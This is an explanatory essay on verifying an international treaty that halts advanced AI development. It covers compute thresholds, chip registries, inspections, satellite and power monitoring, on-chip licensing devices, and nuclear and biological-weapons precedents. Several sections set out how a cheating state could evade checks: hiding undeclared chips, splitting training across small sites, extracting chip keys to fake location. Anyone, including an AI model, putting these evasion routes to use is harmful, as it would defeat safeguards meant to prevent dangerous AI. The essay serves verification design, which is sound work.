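A limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP gives governments some room for error, since a violator that has just crossed it may still be far from building an ASI. If an ASI required 1,000 times as much compute, building one would take about nine and a half months with 100,000 chips and about 79 years with 1,000.

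### How a fixed limit erodes

At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the same compute achieves 27 times as much after three years, and at sixfold it achieves 216 times as much. Sixteen unregistered chips could then do what 432 chips can do today in the slower case, and what 3,456 can do in the faster one. Even in the slower case, governments would have to lower the registration threshold to about half a chip to keep the original level of protection.

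These rates are very uncertain. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 statistical study of language models by Ho and colleagues, whose 95 percent confidence interval ran from a little under twofold to a little over fivefold a year. Over three years, the gain could be anywhere from sixfold to almost 150-fold. A sixfold annual rate lies above that interval, so it is better to treat it as a pessimistic case than as a forecast.

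Past progress is also an imperfect guide to progress during a halt. Researchers would have fewer chances to try new methods on large models, and restrictions on research would slow them further. But AI systems that help with research could speed up progress.

Scher and colleagues would let the coalition's technical body test models from permitted training runs and lower the limits if those models became more capable. The tests would reveal progress that developers used openly, but not a method that a government kept secret.

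### Checks that could start now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, concludes that most methods need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. A government that wanted to start this year would rely mainly on records, visits and people.

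Chip production is a good place to start because few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. The draft treaty would require countries to update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Ansari considers a full registry a near-term project, though analysts can already use trade data to look for smuggling. China's growing chip industry makes checking harder, because foreign inspectors would need Chinese permission to work in its factories.

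Inspectors could also enter data centres immediately, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Continuous visits take a lot of staff, but the method needs no new technology. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, they could require the owner to switch them off and then check that they stayed off.

Surprise visits to undeclared sites are harder to arrange. The draft allows at most 20 a year in each country and requires the Executive Council to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side still would not know what was inside the building.

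Satellites can look for large data centres without anyone's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains why they miss small ones. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about ten megawatts and has cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. In the one open study the paper relies on, an image classifier found every site above ten megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better with secret methods.

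Electricity records can narrow the search, but inspectors would still have to visit sites. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency miners also use a lot of power day and night, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training.

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal what cameras can't, such as the purpose of a project. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. Scher and colleagues also want member countries to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

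A violation should be harder to hide when more people know about it. If 500 people know and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 92 percent. With ten people, it is about 5 percent. But people's decisions aren't independent, because a state can frighten or isolate a whole workforce at once.

### Checks on what chips are doing

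The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, which the draft permits, or to train a forbidden model, so inspectors cannot tell which is happening by counting chips. One way to find out is to have a data centre's operator account for its chip time and show that the unexplained remainder is too small for a violation.

Operators' accounts of how they used their chips would have to be very complete. In a 90-day quarter, a data centre with 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three percent of its chip time, and one with 100,000 chips could do it in about 0.3 percent. The operator of the larger one would therefore have to explain more than 99.7 percent of its chip time.

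Inspectors could check the accounts by repeating some of the work. A developer would save copies of a model at intervals during training, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether they got the same result. If five percent of the records were false, a check of 60 stretches would find at least one false record about 95 percent of the time. Neither side wants to hand over its code and data, so Scher and Thiergart propose doing the reruns in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Such a data centre would be hard to build.

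Software can also guess what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody had tried to fool it. Even at that accuracy, it would misclassify about 500 of every 10,000 jobs.

A more promising option is to limit the connections between chips. Chips must exchange huge amounts of data to train a model together, but need to send out much less to answer questions. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but allow only a slow connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, provided inspectors can visit. Ansari calls building the limit into the chips themselves speculative.

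If an agreement allowed development to continue under supervision, inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the developer was training or using. Secure areas inside some chips could help confirm this without revealing the model, but a determined state might be able to get past their protections. They also would not make the tests better at showing whether the model was controllable.

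### Devices on and beside chips

A chip could also show where it is by answering coded messages from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds would show that the chip was no more than about 1,500 kilometres from the server. According to Ansari, a software version would need only several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

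Another device would enforce renewable licences like those that Scher and colleagues suggest as a safeguard against withdrawal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version in which each licence allows a chip a set number of calculations, after which the chip slows down or stops. This could lengthen the breakout time, because a country that left the agreement would keep its chips but could no longer run them at full speed.

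Ansari cites an estimate that the more demanding of these devices would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. That adds up to five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart think a separate guard processor, which engineers could attach to existing chips, could be ready for use in less than two years.

Ansari argues that these devices can be breakable as long as tampering leaves clear evidence, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This standard is reasonable if inspectors return often, but less reassuring if the owner can tamper with a device and finish a training run before the next visit.

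*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) also says that research has to advance significantly before states can check compliance confidently. Governments could pay for that research without agreeing to a halt.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Inspectors can watch a declared data centre closely, so anyone who cheats has more reason to use chips the inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, though about a million might remain unaccounted for. One percent of those, gathered in one place, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

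Some of the missing chips may be in China. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. American inspectors would want to find them, and Chinese officials would worry just as much about secret American facilities.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that active concealment could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They consider hidden capacity the weakest point in verification. Barten helped write the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

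A party cheating on an AI treaty could hide its chips more easily on land than underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that 100,000 chips could train a model on the seabed, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. An underground site would be much easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be easier still to set up, because deliveries and workers would attract little attention.

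### Training spread across small sites

A cheat could also divide the work among several sites. Sixty sites with 16 chips each would have 960 chips and cost about $30 million, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate of $500,000 for each group of 16. Together they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 30 days if they lost no speed by working across sites, or about 60 days if slow connections halved their speed.

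The draft forbids owners from linking small clusters to carry out a larger training run, but inspectors would have to find the links. None of the sites would stand out from the air or in electricity records. Even if inspectors found one, they might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger run.

Ansari notes that startups have already trained models with up to ten billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or six percent of the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on distributed training for this reason, but people would still know the methods that already work.

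### Gains after training and research with little compute

A limit on training does not stop people from improving a finished model. They can train it further on a narrow set of tasks, use a stronger model's answers to teach a weaker one, or use more computation to answer each question. The draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, but 16 unregistered chips could complete that much training in about six months. Many models are also free to download, so inspectors could not track every copy.

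*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that it is not enough to check a model's total training compute, or how much chip time goes to training. Scher and colleagues agree that it is much easier to tell whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable of contributing much to the creation of an ASI, though each delay makes this less reassuring.

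Research that needs little compute is even harder to detect. A few people with ordinary computers might discover a better training method or a different approach to AI. Inspectors could interview known experts and place auditors in high-risk organisations, but they could not watch the millions of people who know the basic methods. Even close surveillance might not reveal that someone had made such a discovery.

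### Nuclear safeguards count material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare what they have, and inspectors compare those records with what they find. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. It bases its inspection schedule on how long a country would need to turn the material into a bomb, so it aims to detect a diversion within a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within a year if it would need enrichment first.

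The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Its careful accounting of declared nuclear material worked best when someone was also looking for undeclared activities. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were checking its declared material. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gave inspectors more access to look for undeclared activities. It has also used intelligence from member states, which helped expose secret enrichment in Iran.

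### The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspection system. A country that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. It survived for well over a decade after the ban even though tens of thousands of people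 worked in it, far more than the 500 in the whistleblower example.

Inspectors would not necessarily catch a secret biological weapons programme, because a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, and a small sample of a germ can grow into a large stock. Governments negotiated a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. American and Chinese officials could make the same objections to inspections of their data centres.

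### Which precedent AI resembles

Large-scale training is more like the nuclear case because it needs scarce equipment that inspectors can count, a few factories make that equipment, and the biggest sites are hard to hide. An agency modelled on the IAEA could usefully inspect declared chips now.

The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker on timing. The IAEA estimates that a country would need three to 12 months to turn low-enriched uranium into the parts of a bomb, whereas a data centre could switch from permitted work to forbidden training within hours. Periodic visits might be enough for a store of uranium, but the largest data centres would need constant monitoring.

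Checking research, small-scale training and improvements to finished models is more like monitoring biological work than nuclear work. These activities depend on knowledge and common equipment, and the same people can do both permitted and forbidden work. Anyone who has a copy of a trained model can also make more, as with a germ culture. As training methods improve and dangerous AI needs fewer chips, checking compliance will become less like nuclear monitoring and more like biological monitoring.

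Governments may limit only what they can check. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. An article in War on the Rocks recommends that episode to anyone designing limits on AI, because the ban left out the tests that required intrusive verification. The United States had wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union had offered two or three. The partial ban was valuable, but both countries continued to develop weapons through underground tests. An AI agreement that covered chips but not research would have a more serious gap, because the research could make the limit on chips useless.
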